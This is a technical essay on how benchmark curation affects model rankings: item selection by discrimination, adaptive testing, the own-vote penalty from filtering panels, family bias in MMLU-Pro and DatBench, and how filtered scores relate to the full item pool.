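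In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) gave each model a different test. After every answer, their program re-estimated the model's ability and picked the unused item that was most informative at that level. They fitted the items' parameters to the results of 102 models, excluding the six models they later tested and those models' close relatives. To check validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that targets the same ability.

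| Method, with 100 items | Average error in predicted rank | Fluctuation during training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Ability estimate from random items | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Ability estimate from adaptively chosen items | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the gain in validity came from the scoring, which gives more weight to items that separate models well. Selecting items mainly made scores steadier from one training checkpoint to the next. So a builder could get much of the benefit by changing how the suite combines its results, without deleting any items.

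Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled items. For every 100 MMLU questions selected, it picked an average of 0.01 that human reviewers had found to be mislabelled, compared with 0.75 for random selection. This supports DatBench's assumption that low discrimination is often a sign of a faulty item.

### Where the wider gaps come from

Joshi and colleagues present DatBench as better at separating models. They report that the models score between 65% and 80% on the original general questions and between 10% and 65% on DatBench. The published scores make it possible to separate the effects of cleaning and selection. The table gives Qwen3-VL-4B's lead over the older and smaller InternVL2-2B, in percentage points.

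| Capability | Original data | DatBench-Full | DatBench | Added by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 15.3 | 17.7 | 47.2 | 29.5 |
| Documents | 25.7 | 32.4 | 58.6 | 26.2 |
| Text in natural scenes | 32.0 | 36.5 | 48.8 | 12.3 |
| Counting | 16.2 | 9.8 | 17.2 | 7.4 |
| Grounding | 49.3 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 0.2 |
| Spatial reasoning | 3.8 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 0.0 |

On general questions, changing the format and removing blind-solvable and faulty items widened the gap between models by 2.4 points. Selecting the items that best separate models widened it by another 29.5 points, 92% of the total increase. On counting questions, the same changes to format and items narrowed the gap, and selection restored it to about its original size.

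Selecting the items that best separate models widens the gaps between their scores almost by definition. An item has a high point-biserial correlation when high-scoring models pass it and low-scoring models fail it, so a set of such items must show a large difference between those same models. Part of that difference is real, because some items track ability better than others, and the rest is due to chance.

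Selecting items by their correlation with overall scores can separate models by luck alone. Suppose 27 models answer every item by tossing a coin, and their overall scores come from a different test. If we keep the tenth of the items with the highest correlations, a model one standard deviation above average on the other test will score about 67% on them, and a model one standard deviation below average will score about 33%. If both answered the same items again, they would score about 50%. DatBench's pool contains plenty of items that measure ability, so luck must account for much less of the wider spread in its scores, but the published scores don't show how much luck contributed.

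Even taken at face value, the wider gap doesn't mean that DatBench separates models more precisely than DatBench-Full. If DatBench has 5,000 general items, which would fit the largest reduction that Joshi and colleagues report, its 47.2-point gap has a resolution of about 56. DatBench-Full's 17.7-point gap, on nearly 60,000 items, has a resolution of about 62. A random 5,000 of those items would give 18. So if DatBench's gap held up for new models, selection would have saved most of the computation with little loss of precision, which would be a considerable achievement.

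### Testing the selection on unseen models

To check how much of the gap carries over to other models, a builder can choose the items using two thirds of the models and then score the remaining third on them. It is best to hold out whole families, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. If the gaps between the held-out models are much wider on the chosen items than on a random sample of the same size, the chosen items track ability in general. If the gaps are about equal, the extra width came from luck or from something peculiar to the models used to choose the items.

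Joshi and colleagues state that their selection keeps evaluation "stable across unseen model architectures", but they report no test of this claim, and nobody else seems to have published one for DatBench. Heineman and colleagues' selection of subtasks by signal-to-noise ratio had a similar gap in testing.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*. They used one group of six models to choose sets of 100 items, then measured the gaps between neighbouring models in another group. They divided those gaps by the gaps on the full benchmark, so a value of 1 means no change.

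| Benchmark | Chosen with the Qwen3 models being scored | Chosen with a mixed group of other models | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.90 | 1.53 | 0.99 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 1.68 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| PopQA (facts about named people, places and works) | 6.06 | 3.28 | 1.00 |

Less than a third of the extra width carried over from the mixed group to the Qwen3 models on GPQA, almost none on TriviaQA, and nearly half on PopQA. The ranking was also worse in some cases. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 1.000 for items chosen with the Qwen3 models and 0.720 for items chosen with the mixed group.

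We can't infer the loss for DatBench from these numbers, because Hu and colleagues used a much smaller panel (six models rather than 27) and a different rule for selecting items. They had each model answer every item 20 times, which removes much of the luck in single answers, so most of the loss they found probably comes from real differences between model families. A larger panel from the same few families would not fix that loss.

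In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues used 80% of 213 models to choose items and the remaining 20% to test the result. Across five benchmarks, their short tests missed the unseen models' full scores by 2.7% on average, or 2.3% with a statistical correction. This is good evidence that a short test can stand in for a long one. But a test that reproduces the full scores also reproduces the gaps between models, so the result doesn't support the claim that selection makes measurement sharper.

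*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), a generator of safety, security and privacy tests, used three separate groups of models. The first guided the writing of the questions, the second supplied the results for selecting them, and the third, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, was used for the final rankings. This meant that no model's score could benefit from its own part in the selection. DatBench, by contrast, scores the same models that it used to select its items, so the scores of models released later are not strictly comparable with the published ones.

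### What agreement with the total score leaves out

Selecting items by point-biserial correlation can damage a benchmark even if the selection passes every check on unseen models, because the correlation measures how well an item agrees with the rest of the test. If the test covers several abilities, the items that agree best with the total score measure the ability that contributes most to it.

Suppose 90% of a pool tests ability A and 10% tests ability B, the two abilities are unrelated, and models vary equally in both. An item that correlates at 0.5 with ability A will correlate at about 0.5 with the total score, but an item that measures B equally well will correlate with the total at only 0.06. If a builder keeps the 40% of items with the highest correlations, hardly any B items will remain. If models that are good at A tend to be bad at B, good B items can even correlate negatively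 with the total and look faulty.

DatBench's document items could have this problem. About 85% of them are questions about book covers from OCR-VQA. Joshi and colleagues describe the overall score only as "continuous model capability", so it isn't clear whether they calculated it for each dataset or for a whole capability. If they used the whole capability, a question about a receipt or a form was kept only if results on it correlated with results on the book-cover questions. Selecting a fixed number of items from each dataset, and correlating each item only with others from the same dataset, would avoid this.

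Results from safety benchmarks suggest that benchmarks often measure a mix of abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds three main factors in the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Deniz and colleagues found that, in a collection of nine safety tests, seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and two measure whether its output contains harmful language. The ranking from all nine tests combined had a correlation of −0.016 with a ranking on newly written safety prompts. Using only the seven refusal tests raised the correlation to 0.670.

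A builder can check for this before selecting items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends item factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose results rise and fall together. It can show whether a benchmark measures one ability, several, or merely an effect of the answer format. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) has extended its earlier work on adaptive testing with BenchMIRT, which estimates several abilities from the results of a single benchmark.

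Selecting the items with the highest correlations also keeps duplicates. If one question has a correlation of 0.7, so will 50 near-copies of it. Together the copies add 35 to the total discriminative power, while 50 different questions with a correlation of 0.6 would add only 30, even though the copies measure hardly more than one question does. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no explicit safeguard against this and that, in extreme cases, the selection could become "degenerate or repetitive". They rely on the variety of the source data, which is risky for VQA-v2 because it has several questions about each picture. Other builders limit duplicates directly. Wang and colleagues group items by their statistical properties and keep one from each group, while Deniz and colleagues delete near-copies and require a minimum difference in wording between the items they select.

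A test's items can correlate too strongly with one another, even when none are duplicates and all measure the same ability. Stronger correlations make the test more reliable, but beyond a certain point they make the score a worse measure of ability. The psychologist Jane Loevinger described this in 1954 as the *attenuation paradox*.

For example, the five models from earlier could take a test made up entirely of items that only the top two solve. Each item would have a correlation of 0.82, the highest that any item can reach with those scores. The models that scored 20, 40 and 50 would all get 0%, and those that scored 60 and 80 would both get 100%. The test would contain no more information than a single item, even though it would give the same result every time and have the highest possible total discriminative power. The gap between the models that scored 50 and 60 would grow from 10 points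 to 100, and every other gap between neighbours would disappear.

Something like this may have happened in DatBench's document scores. Selection increased Qwen2.5-VL-3B's lead over InternVL3-9B, a model from another family, from 22.1 points on DatBench-Full to 38.8 on DatBench. But it reduced the same model's lead over Qwen3-VL-4B, another Qwen model, from 6.9 points to 0.1. A builder can limit this effect by sorting the items into bands of difficulty and choosing the most discriminating ones within each band, so that some items distinguish among weak models and others among strong ones.

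The best items for one range of models are also unlikely to be the best for another. Joshi and colleagues expect the questions that best separate models to change for larger models and for models allowed to write more than their tests' limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments). They propose repeating the selection as new models appear. This would keep the suite useful, but each repetition would produce a different test, and its scores could be compared with earlier ones only if some items stayed the same.

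### Telling hard items from noisy ones

A very hard item and a badly made one can produce the same results. If a four-option question is sound but too hard for all 27 models on a panel, about seven will guess correctly, and which seven is a matter of luck. The item's correlation will be close to zero and will be negative about half the time, as it would be for a question with a meaningless answer key.

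Simpler measures of disagreement do worse. Deniz and colleagues rate an item's ability to separate models by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that succeed, so the rating is highest when half of them do. In the five-model example, the item that the top two solve and the item that only the models at 20 and 50 solve both get 0.24. The measure depends only on how many models succeed, so a builder who uses it needs other evidence that an item is sound. For this reason, Deniz and colleagues take their reference answers from outside sources, such as Wikipedia.

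DatBench's reserve for hard items helps only with items that every panel model fails. A sound item that only the best two of the 27 models solve is not eligible, and its correlation can't get much above 0.5, so DatBench will often select items of middling difficulty instead. Hard items like this would best separate the next, slightly stronger models. Hofmann and colleagues face a related limit. Their method assigns the same maximum difficulty to all the items that none of the 102 models solved, so it doesn't show which of those a new model should find easier.

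Hu and colleagues try to separate bad luck from real anomalies by collecting repeated answers, since a single answer from each model can't distinguish the two. They rank six models from weakest to strongest and have each answer every item 20 times. On a normal item, the share of correct answers rises with model strength. They record where in the ranking it rises and how abruptly, and they flag the item if a stronger model does worse than a weaker one by more than chance would plausibly explain.

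The share of flagged items varies widely. It is 48% to 58% on GPQA, depending on which six models they use, and 4% to 8% on MATH. On GSM8K it is 4% with one model family and 28% with a mixed group. The items they inspected included some with duplicate answer options, wrong reference answers or an unclear reference to a person or thing, and one that their own software had misread. But they caution that a flag can also mean that some models specialise in the topic. It seems unlikely that half of GPQA is faulty, so deleting every flagged item would probably remove many sound questions from a benchmark that experts wrote to be hard.

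Zhou, Huang and colleagues report in *Lost in Benchmarks?* that smaller sets of items chosen with item response theory agree better with human preferences between models. Because these preferences come from outside the benchmark, they provide a useful check on the whole set. However, they are only a rough guide to ability on hard technical questions, and good agreement for the set doesn't show which of its items are sound.

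The most practical way to check a single item is to test it on models much stronger than the panel. If several strong models from different families consistently give the reference answer to a question that the panel answers at random, the question is probably hard but sound, and a builder should keep it even though its correlation is near zero. If they consistently agree on a different answer, the reference answer is probably wrong. If they disagree, a person has to review the question.

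## How the models used for filtering affect the ranking

Suppose a builder wants hard questions and keeps an item only if at most one of four models solves it. When exactly one of the first three models solves an item, the fourth model's answer decides whether the item stays. If the fourth model fails, the item stays and that model gets no credit for it. If the fourth model succeeds, the builder removes the item and that model loses the point it would have earned.

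Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that when a filter keeps the items that few panel models solve, a model's own vote cannot raise its score on the kept items, provided that the benchmark scores the same answers that the filter used. This holds for any panel, threshold and pool. The points a model loses because of its own vote are its *own-vote penalty*.

### Why a vote can only hurt

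The proof compares two panels that are identical except that one includes a model $m$ and the other includes an outside model $u$ in its place. The panels can differ on whether to keep an item only if the remaining members leave it exactly at the threshold and just one of $m$ and $u$ solves it. In that case, only the panel containing the model that fails the item keeps it.

So when $m$ takes the seat from $u$, the test gains some items that $m$ fails and loses some that $m$ solves. Call these numbers $e$ and $r$. If $m$ has accuracy $q$ on the items that $u$'s panel keeps, and $m$'s own panel keeps $K$ items, then $m$ loses

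$$\frac{e\,q + r\,(1-q)}{K}$$

which cannot be negative. For example, suppose that $u$'s panel keeps 200 items and $m$ solves 60 of them, or 30%. With $m$ in the seat, ten items that it fails come in and ten that it solves go out. It now solves 50 of 200, or 25%, although its answers have not changed.

If the benchmark scores other answers, such as the model's replies to a reworded prompt, filtering can raise or lower the model's score. The model still loses points to the extent that it fails and solves the same items as it did during filtering.

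By the same reasoning, each of DatBench's filters affects panel models differently. The blind filter uses answers that models gave without the image, so it could help or hurt a panel model. It probably hurts, because it removes questions the model answered correctly without the image, and the model would get most of those right with the image too. The filter for faulty items can only help a panel model, because an item can be removed if the model fails it but is protected if the model gets it right. The final selection favours items that strong models solve and weak ones fail, so it tends to help strong panel models and hurt weak ones. The DatBench paper reports no measurement of these effects.

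### The size of the penalty

Li measured the penalty on archived results from MMLU and from BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 programming tasks. Both have a harder version built using model votes. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel solve, among other criteria, and MMLU-Pro removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li applied these rules to many random panels. For each model in a panel, Li recorded that model's score on the items kept when an outside model replaced it, and again on the items kept when an outside model replaced a different member. The penalty is the difference between the two scores.

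On BigCodeBench, a panel model's loss fell from 4.07 points with 8 models on the panel to 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, it fell from 6.48 points with 8 models to 1.03 with 64. A loss of 4 to 6 points can move a model several places on a leaderboard where scores are close.

As the panel grows, the penalty shrinks faster on BigCodeBench than on MMLU. On BigCodeBench, the penalty multiplied by the panel size stayed between 32 and 38 at every size, so doubling the panel roughly halves the penalty. On MMLU, the same product rose from 39 with 4 models to 66 with 32, so the penalty falls more slowly than the panel grows. Interpolating to 27 models, the size of DatBench's panel, gives a penalty per member of about 1.3 points under the BigCodeBench rule and roughly 2 under the MMLU-Pro rule.

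Panel models from the same *line*, such as the various Llama-2 models, add to the penalty because they tend to fail the same items. When Li replaced a model together with the rest of its line, the MMLU penalty with 64 panel models rose from 1.03 to about 1.7 points. As the panel grew, the part of the penalty due to related models did not shrink in proportion to the part due to the model itself, because a larger random panel also contains more models from each line. The part due to related models stayed between 0.09 and 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and between 0.25 and 1.26 on MMLU.

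Models used for filtering are penalized even on answers that the filter did not use, though by less. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, a detailed description inside the code and a shorter instruction in plain language. Li filtered the tasks using the answers of eight-model panels to the first format, then scored the models' answers to the second. Panel models lost 1.24 points on the second format, compared with 4.05 on the answers used for filtering. Models outside the panel lost almost nothing, so the kept tasks were not just harder for everyone. Between 31% and 34% of the penalty carried over to the other format across panel sizes from 4 to 64, and when the formats were swapped.

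That third presumably reflects tasks on which a model is weak in either format. The other two thirds depend on the exact prompt or on luck in a single answer. A builder can remove the part due to luck by rerunning the panel models after filtering and scoring only the new answers. The archive has only one run per model and format, so it can't show how much of the penalty would remain after a rerun with the same prompt.

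These experiments have other limits. Li drew the panels at random, whereas benchmark builders choose theirs. Li also identified each model's line from its name. The confidence intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of tasks or questions but not from the choice of models, and Li describes the work on model filters as exploratory. These limits don't affect the sign of the own-vote penalty, which follows from the algebra.

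### Models that never voted

A new model can be at a disadvantage because other models from its line were on the panel. To test this, Li built pairs of eight-model panels from BigCodeBench results. The concentrated panel in each pair had four models from one line and four from other lines. For the spread panel, Li kept one model from the first line and replaced the other three with similarly strong models from lines not already on the panel. The panels voted using results from one prompt format, and Li scored the remaining models from the first line using results from the other format.

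Those models scored 0.66 points lower on the concentrated panel's tasks than on the spread panel's, relative to similarly accurate models from lines with the same seats on both panels (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). Li had decided in advance to call any effect under one point "detectable but small". The effect was detectable in six of the seven lines, where it ranged from 0.33 to just under 1 point. Only Qwen had enough models for a test with 16 panel members, and that test's estimate of 0.40 points was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The disadvantage would probably be larger if the panel and the scored models had answered the same prompts, as they usually do in practice.

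An earlier technique, *adversarial filtering*, is more extreme because it filters items against a single model, the adversary. In the AFLite method, the adversary converts each item into a list of numbers, and many simple classifiers learn to predict the answer from those numbers. The method deletes the items that most classifiers get right and repeats the process until few such items remain. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with 18 different adversaries on four sets of language-understanding questions and scored all 18 models on each filtered set.

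Filtering with stronger models left harder questions. In MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the tested models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The ranking of the tested models also changed depending on which model was used for filtering. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may just be noise, since a few items can reorder models whose scores are all close to chance.

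Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when the adversary used for filtering shared its pretrained base, and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern. The adversary and the scored model were separately trained copies of that base, so sharing a base was enough to cause the drop.

Something similar happened with ANLI, a dataset of questions people wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds. It scored well below chance on those questions, while most other models scored near chance.

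Adversarial filtering also left a higher proportion of doubtful items. Five people had labelled each MNLI item, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed about the items that remained.

### The MMLU-Pro panel

Four of the eight models used to filter MMLU-Pro were from the Llama-2 line. The filter removed a question if at least five models answered it correctly, so any question that all four Llama-2 models failed stayed in. If all four answered correctly, one more correct answer was enough to remove the question.

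The votes are not public, so Li could not rerun the filter. Li matched MMLU-Pro's questions to the original MMLU by their text, which identified 6,580 of the 14,042 original questions as kept. Li then looked up how models in a public archive had done on the kept questions. The archive included five of the eight filter models. From the full MMLU to the kept questions, their accuracy fell 1.68 points more than that of non-voting systems with similar overall accuracy. None of the 53,130 groups of five non-voting systems that Li also tested showed an extra drop that large.

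Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points, Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B lost about one each, while Yi-6B gained 1.06. These results are consistent with the proof because the archived answers are not the ones used as votes, and Li compared each model with other systems rather than with a panel that excluded its vote.

The evidence is weaker for MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which has up to ten answer options instead of four. The estimated loss was similar, at 1.57 points, but 14% of the comparison groups lost at least as much.

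Li then counted how many pairs of systems ranked in a different order on the kept questions than on all the MMLU questions. The table compares these counts with those for random subsets that have the same number of questions per subject. The last column gives the counts for subsets that also match the kept questions on estimated difficulty and on which option is correct. "Other systems" are those not derived from any of the filter models.

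| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Changed order | Random subsets | Closely matched subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five filter models and 70 other systems | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 | |
| The same, both at 30% or above on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 | |
| Two other systems | 1,191 | 113 | 6–19 | 46–63 |
| The same, both at 30% or above | 241 | 3 | 0–4 | 1–5 |
| A Llama-2-7b descendant and another system | 770 | 315 | 1–9 | 34–44 |

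Of the 261 pairs that changed order, 254 included at least one system that scored below 30% on the kept questions. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and 31 of the weaker systems scored between 24.2% and 27.3%. Their order on such hard questions is mostly due to chance, as it was after the strongest adversarial filters. Among systems that could answer a reasonable share of the kept questions, the order changed no more than it would on a random subset.

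Descendants of Llama-2-7b, by contrast, changed places with other systems in 315 of 770 pairs, at least seven times the rate on the closely matched subsets. Li calls a reversal established when each of the two systems has a statistically significant lead on a different set, after correcting for the number of pairs. Li found no established reversals among the 75 systems in the first row, but found 36 after adding 79 systems descended from the filter models. In all 36, the system that fell behind was descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

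MMLU-Pro went through a human review after the filter, and the release does not show which step removed each question. Li therefore could not separate the effect of the Llama-2 votes from that of the review. The closely matched subsets were also up to 2 points easier than the kept questions, and Li chose the 30% cut-off after seeing the results. There is no obvious reason why a review for errors would disadvantage descendants of Llama-2 in particular, so the panel is the most likely cause of that pattern, but the data do not prove it.

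### Items that favour one family

Which models are in a panel matters because equally good models from different families succeed on different items. Psychologists who study tests call this *differential item functioning*. In a 2026 study summarised by Li, Lee, Cho and colleagues compared descendants of Llama and Qwen that had the same total scores. In five of six benchmarks, the two families differed strongly on more than a third of the items. The researchers then selected items with features that predicted which family would do better, and turned a near-tie into a lead of 6 to 11 points for either family.

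Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied how such items affect close comparisons. They used the results of thousands of open models from five families. For each item, they estimated how much better or worse each family did than its models' general ability would predict, then kept the half of the items on which the families differed least. They weighted this half so that each subject and level of difficulty counted as much as before, and compared it with random halves weighted the same way. To keep models from influencing the choice of items they were scored on, they divided the models' publishers into two groups, used one group's models to choose the items and scored the other's, then swapped the groups.

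The table covers pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one point of each other. A figure of 50% would mean that the original order predicted the new one no better than chance.

| Benchmark | Changed order on the family-neutral half | Changed order on a typical random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
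| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings hardly moved. Across all pairs from different families, however far apart, only 2.5% to 4.2% changed order.

Model families account for only part of this effect. In the four benchmarks where the family-neutral half made a difference, near-tied models from the same family also changed order about 10 points more often than on random halves. For pairs from different families, the excess was 7 to 18 points larger. No family gained on every benchmark, so the results don't support a general correction in favour of, say, Llama models. The size of the effect also depends on the statistical method used to estimate ability. With a different method, the excess over random halves fell from 17–29 points to 8–23.

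Zheng and Yang caution that their family-neutral half is not a better test and that their results do not justify removing the other items. One family may do better on an item simply because its developer trained it well on that topic. Their experiment shows which comparisons are most at risk when a panel of models from one or two families is used to filter items, but it does not measure the panel's effect because it involved no vote on difficulty.

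### When the choice of panel makes little difference

Li found no established reversals in three well-known subsets of coding benchmarks. The number of model pairs that changed order was also within the range for random subsets of the same size.

| Subset | Tasks kept | Pairs of systems | Changed order | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 of 2,294 | 276 | 4 | 1–9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 1,699 | 276 | 2 | 0–6 |
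| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 of 1,140 | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |

Only BigCodeBench-Hard tests filtering by models, because SWE-bench Lite used fixed rules about the kind of task and SWE-bench Verified relied on engineers' reviews. BigCodeBench-Hard is also too small to reveal modest shifts. If two models disagree on 20% of its 148 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so a penalty of 2 or 3 points for one model would go unnoticed. The result does rule out a large-scale reordering of the leaderboard.

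*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports similarly stable rankings with a more cautious filtering rule. Using seven models from seven organisations, the researchers removed most of the questions that all seven answered correctly and with high confidence. They also removed near-duplicates and questions that all seven could answer from the options alone. This cut MMLU by 43% and the ARC science questions by 69%. The rankings of 29 models before and after filtering had correlations between 0.95 and 0.98, so only about 4 to 10 of the 406 possible pairs of models changed order.

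Some of this stability is expected, since questions that two models both get right do not affect their order. Gupta and colleagues also repeated the filtering with smaller panels. With four models instead of seven, the filtering removed about 50% of MMLU questions, up from 43%. They compared only how many questions each panel removed, so panels with similar shares could still have removed different questions.

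*MulTaBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables combined with text or images, provides the most thorough check of whether different panels make the same choices. It selected whole datasets instead of single items. It accepted a dataset if at least three of a panel of five prediction models did better with both kinds of input than with one, and better still after the text or image component was tuned to the task. The paper later repeated the selection for 56 text datasets, using all 252 possible panels of five from a set of ten models. Every panel made the same decision on 33 datasets, and over 90% of panels agreed on another 12. The panels split evenly on four.

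The agreement is less demanding than it sounds, because under a three-out-of-five rule every possible panel accepts a dataset once eight of the ten models support it. It is still good evidence that majority decisions about clear cases do not depend on which models vote. The builders also checked whether two panel models from the same family tended to vote together. Those two agreed on 78% of the datasets, no more often than one of them agreed with an unrelated model.

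A stable selection can still favour or disadvantage the models on the panel. The *MulTaBench* paper warns that the benchmark cannot fairly rank its panel models, because the builders chose datasets on which those models had improved in a particular way. This selection favours the panel, whereas filtering for hard questions disadvantages it.

### Remedies

Adding models to the filtering panel reduces the penalty each member takes from its own vote, quickly on BigCodeBench and more slowly on MMLU. It does little about the filter's effect on related models unless the new members come from other model families. The threshold for removing an item also has to rise as the panel grows, or a blind filter like DatBench's will remove even more sound items because of lucky guesses.

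Using models from several lines on the filtering panel reduces the disadvantage to their relatives, but not the effect of a panel model's vote on its own score. In Li's experiment, spreading the places on the panel across more lines removed a disadvantage of 0.66 points for the line that had held half of them. The lines that gained a place lost at most 0.26 points relative to comparable models. Each of the eight panel models would still lose about 4 points through its own vote, and Li did not test whether the mixed panel produced a more accurate ranking. Phang and colleagues had earlier suggested combining several adversary models, but they expected the filter to keep selecting items with disputed labels.

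A builder should also check how mixed a panel really is. The builders of *DatBench* call theirs "diverse" despite its many Qwen models.

Choosing items with one group of models and scoring another, as in SSP-Bench, eliminates the own-vote penalty. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) does the same when it shortens existing benchmarks for comparison. However, the models in the first group get no comparable score. Swapping the groups, as Zheng and Yang did, gives every model a score, but the two groups then answer different items. A builder can therefore rank the models within each group but cannot safely merge the two rankings.

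Dividing models by publisher, as Zheng and Yang did, may separate models that share a base, because many publishers release their own versions of the same base model. Li points out that nobody has tested whether part of the effect passes between such models when they are on opposite sides of the split. Models fell far in 2021 when the adversary only shared their base, so it would be safer to assume that it does and to divide the models by base.

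Publishing each panel model's vote on every candidate item lets other people measure the bias, though it doesn't remove it. They can replace the votes of one model or a whole model family, rebuild the kept set and check whether one model still leads another. For MMLU-Pro, readers could have seen which questions were kept because of the Llama-2 models' votes.

Li recommends that builders also name the panel models and their families and state the exact filtering rule, including how it handles ties. For example, MMLU-Pro's rule would keep a question that exactly four of eight models solve, while BigCodeBench-Hard's would remove it. Score tables should list panel models and their relatives separately and show whether the scored answers are the same ones used for filtering. This takes little extra work, since the builder has already collected all the data.

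The easiest way to avoid ranking the models used for filtering is to choose older models that no longer need comparing. Their votes cannot count directly against a new model, though they may still count against all of its developer's models. Older models are also weaker, so filtering with them will leave in many questions that current models answer easily.

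## What the combined score describes after curation

A filtered suite scores models only on the items that remain. How well that score describes a wider set of questions depends on how the models do on the removed items. If a filter removes a share $W$ of those questions, the difference between two models over all of them is

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} = (1-W)\,\Delta_{\text{kept}} + W\,\Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

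Li proves that this identity holds for any score that averages over items, whatever rule was used to remove items, as long as both sets are marked with the same scheme.

DatBench's blind filter removed 54% of the pool. If model A leads by 3 points on the kept items, A and its rival tie over the whole pool when the rival leads on the removed items by

$$\frac{1-W}{W}\times 3 = \frac{0.46}{0.54}\times 3 \approx 2.6$$

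points. With any larger lead there, the rival is ahead overall. The break-even varies by capability. For general questions, where the blind filter removed 72% of the items, the rival needs a lead of only 1.2 points on the removed items. For diagrams and tables, where it removed 16%, the rival needs 15 points.

A large $W$ can be harmless. Deleting 99% of a pool at random leaves the expected difference between the two models unchanged, because the removed items resemble the kept ones. A large $W$ becomes a problem when the rule for removing items depends on something on which the models differ. If $W$ exceeds one half and there are no results on the removed items, the kept items cannot show which model scores higher on the full pool, even if one model gets every kept item right and the other gets none.

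A builder who has run the panel on the whole pool already has most of the missing information. Publishing $W$ and each model's score on the removed items for each filter would let readers calculate the difference for whichever population they care about.

### Which removed items belong to the target population

The removed share in the identity should include only items from the target population. For a vision-language suite, the target could be the questions users ask about images, or it could be the use of vision.

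| Removed items | Users' questions about images | Use of vision |
|---|---|---|
| Items with wrong answer keys | Only with a corrected key | Only with a corrected key |
| Questions answerable from knowledge or wording, such as the stages of a mosquito's life | Yes | No |
| Questions with a typical answer, such as the white toilet | Yes | Yes |
| Easy questions that need the picture | Yes | Yes |

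An item with a wrong answer key measures agreement with a mistake, so neither target includes it as marked. The underlying question may still belong, and if wrong keys are common in one subject, deleting those items leaves a gap in that subject. Deleting questions about blurred pictures can also leave a gap. Users send blurred photographs, and a good answer is often that the picture doesn't show enough. An item that accepts only one specific answer can't measure that, so removing it is right, but the suite then doesn't test how models handle such photographs.

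The argument for keeping blind-solvable items is that users want the right answer, whether it comes from the picture or from general knowledge. A stronger language component is therefore an advantage to someone choosing an assistant. Joshi and colleagues argue against keeping these items because a strong language component can hide improvements in the parts of a model that process images. That matters to a team that has changed only those parts and wants to know whether the change helped. Whether an answer comes from the picture also matters to a user who can't see it and so can't catch a confident guess when the picture is unusual.

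Keeping every item doesn't produce a representative sample of users' questions either. VQA-v2 makes up nearly half of DatBench's pool because it is a large dataset, and that share doesn't reflect how often people ask similar questions about images. There is therefore no particular reason to think the original score describes everyday use better than the curated one.

Even if the target is the use of vision, some blind-solvable items belong to it, such as the white toilets. Nobody has measured what proportion of the items removed by DatBench's blind filter belong to the target, but suppose it is half. The target then consists of the 46% of the pool that the filter kept and another 27% that it removed, so $W$ is 0.37. A 3-point lead on the kept items would reverse if the rival led by more than 5.1 points on the removed items that belong to the target.

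Easy items usually belong to both targets, and leaving them out exaggerates the gaps between models. If both models got the removed 54% of items right, a 3-point lead on the kept items is a 1.4-point lead over the whole pool. Easy items can also show that a new model fails at something older models did reliably. For example, Joshi and colleagues found that models that reason at length scored about 53.5% lower (in relative terms) at reading text in scenes than their ordinary versions did.

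### A measured reversal

Benchmark builders seldom publish results on the items they leave out, so there are few direct tests of whether a ranking of models would hold if those items were restored. Li ran one on WN18RR, a benchmark built from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". Each query gives one set and a relation, and a model ranks candidates for the set at the other end. WN18RR contains 41,105 of the 112,199 sets that these relations connect in WordNet. The other 63% tend to have fewer links in the training data, with a median of two compared with four for the included sets.

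Li trained five models on the fuller WordNet data and added a baseline that favours common answers. Each ranked the right answer to each of the same 6,266 queries, first against the kept candidates and then against all of them. The main measure was AUC, the average share of wrong candidates that a model ranks below the right one.

The model DistMult led the model ConvE by 0.57 points on the kept candidates, but ConvE led by 1.04 points on all candidates. For the order to reverse, DistMult's score minus ConvE's had to be more than 0.90 points lower on the excluded candidates than on the kept ones, and it was 2.53 points lower.

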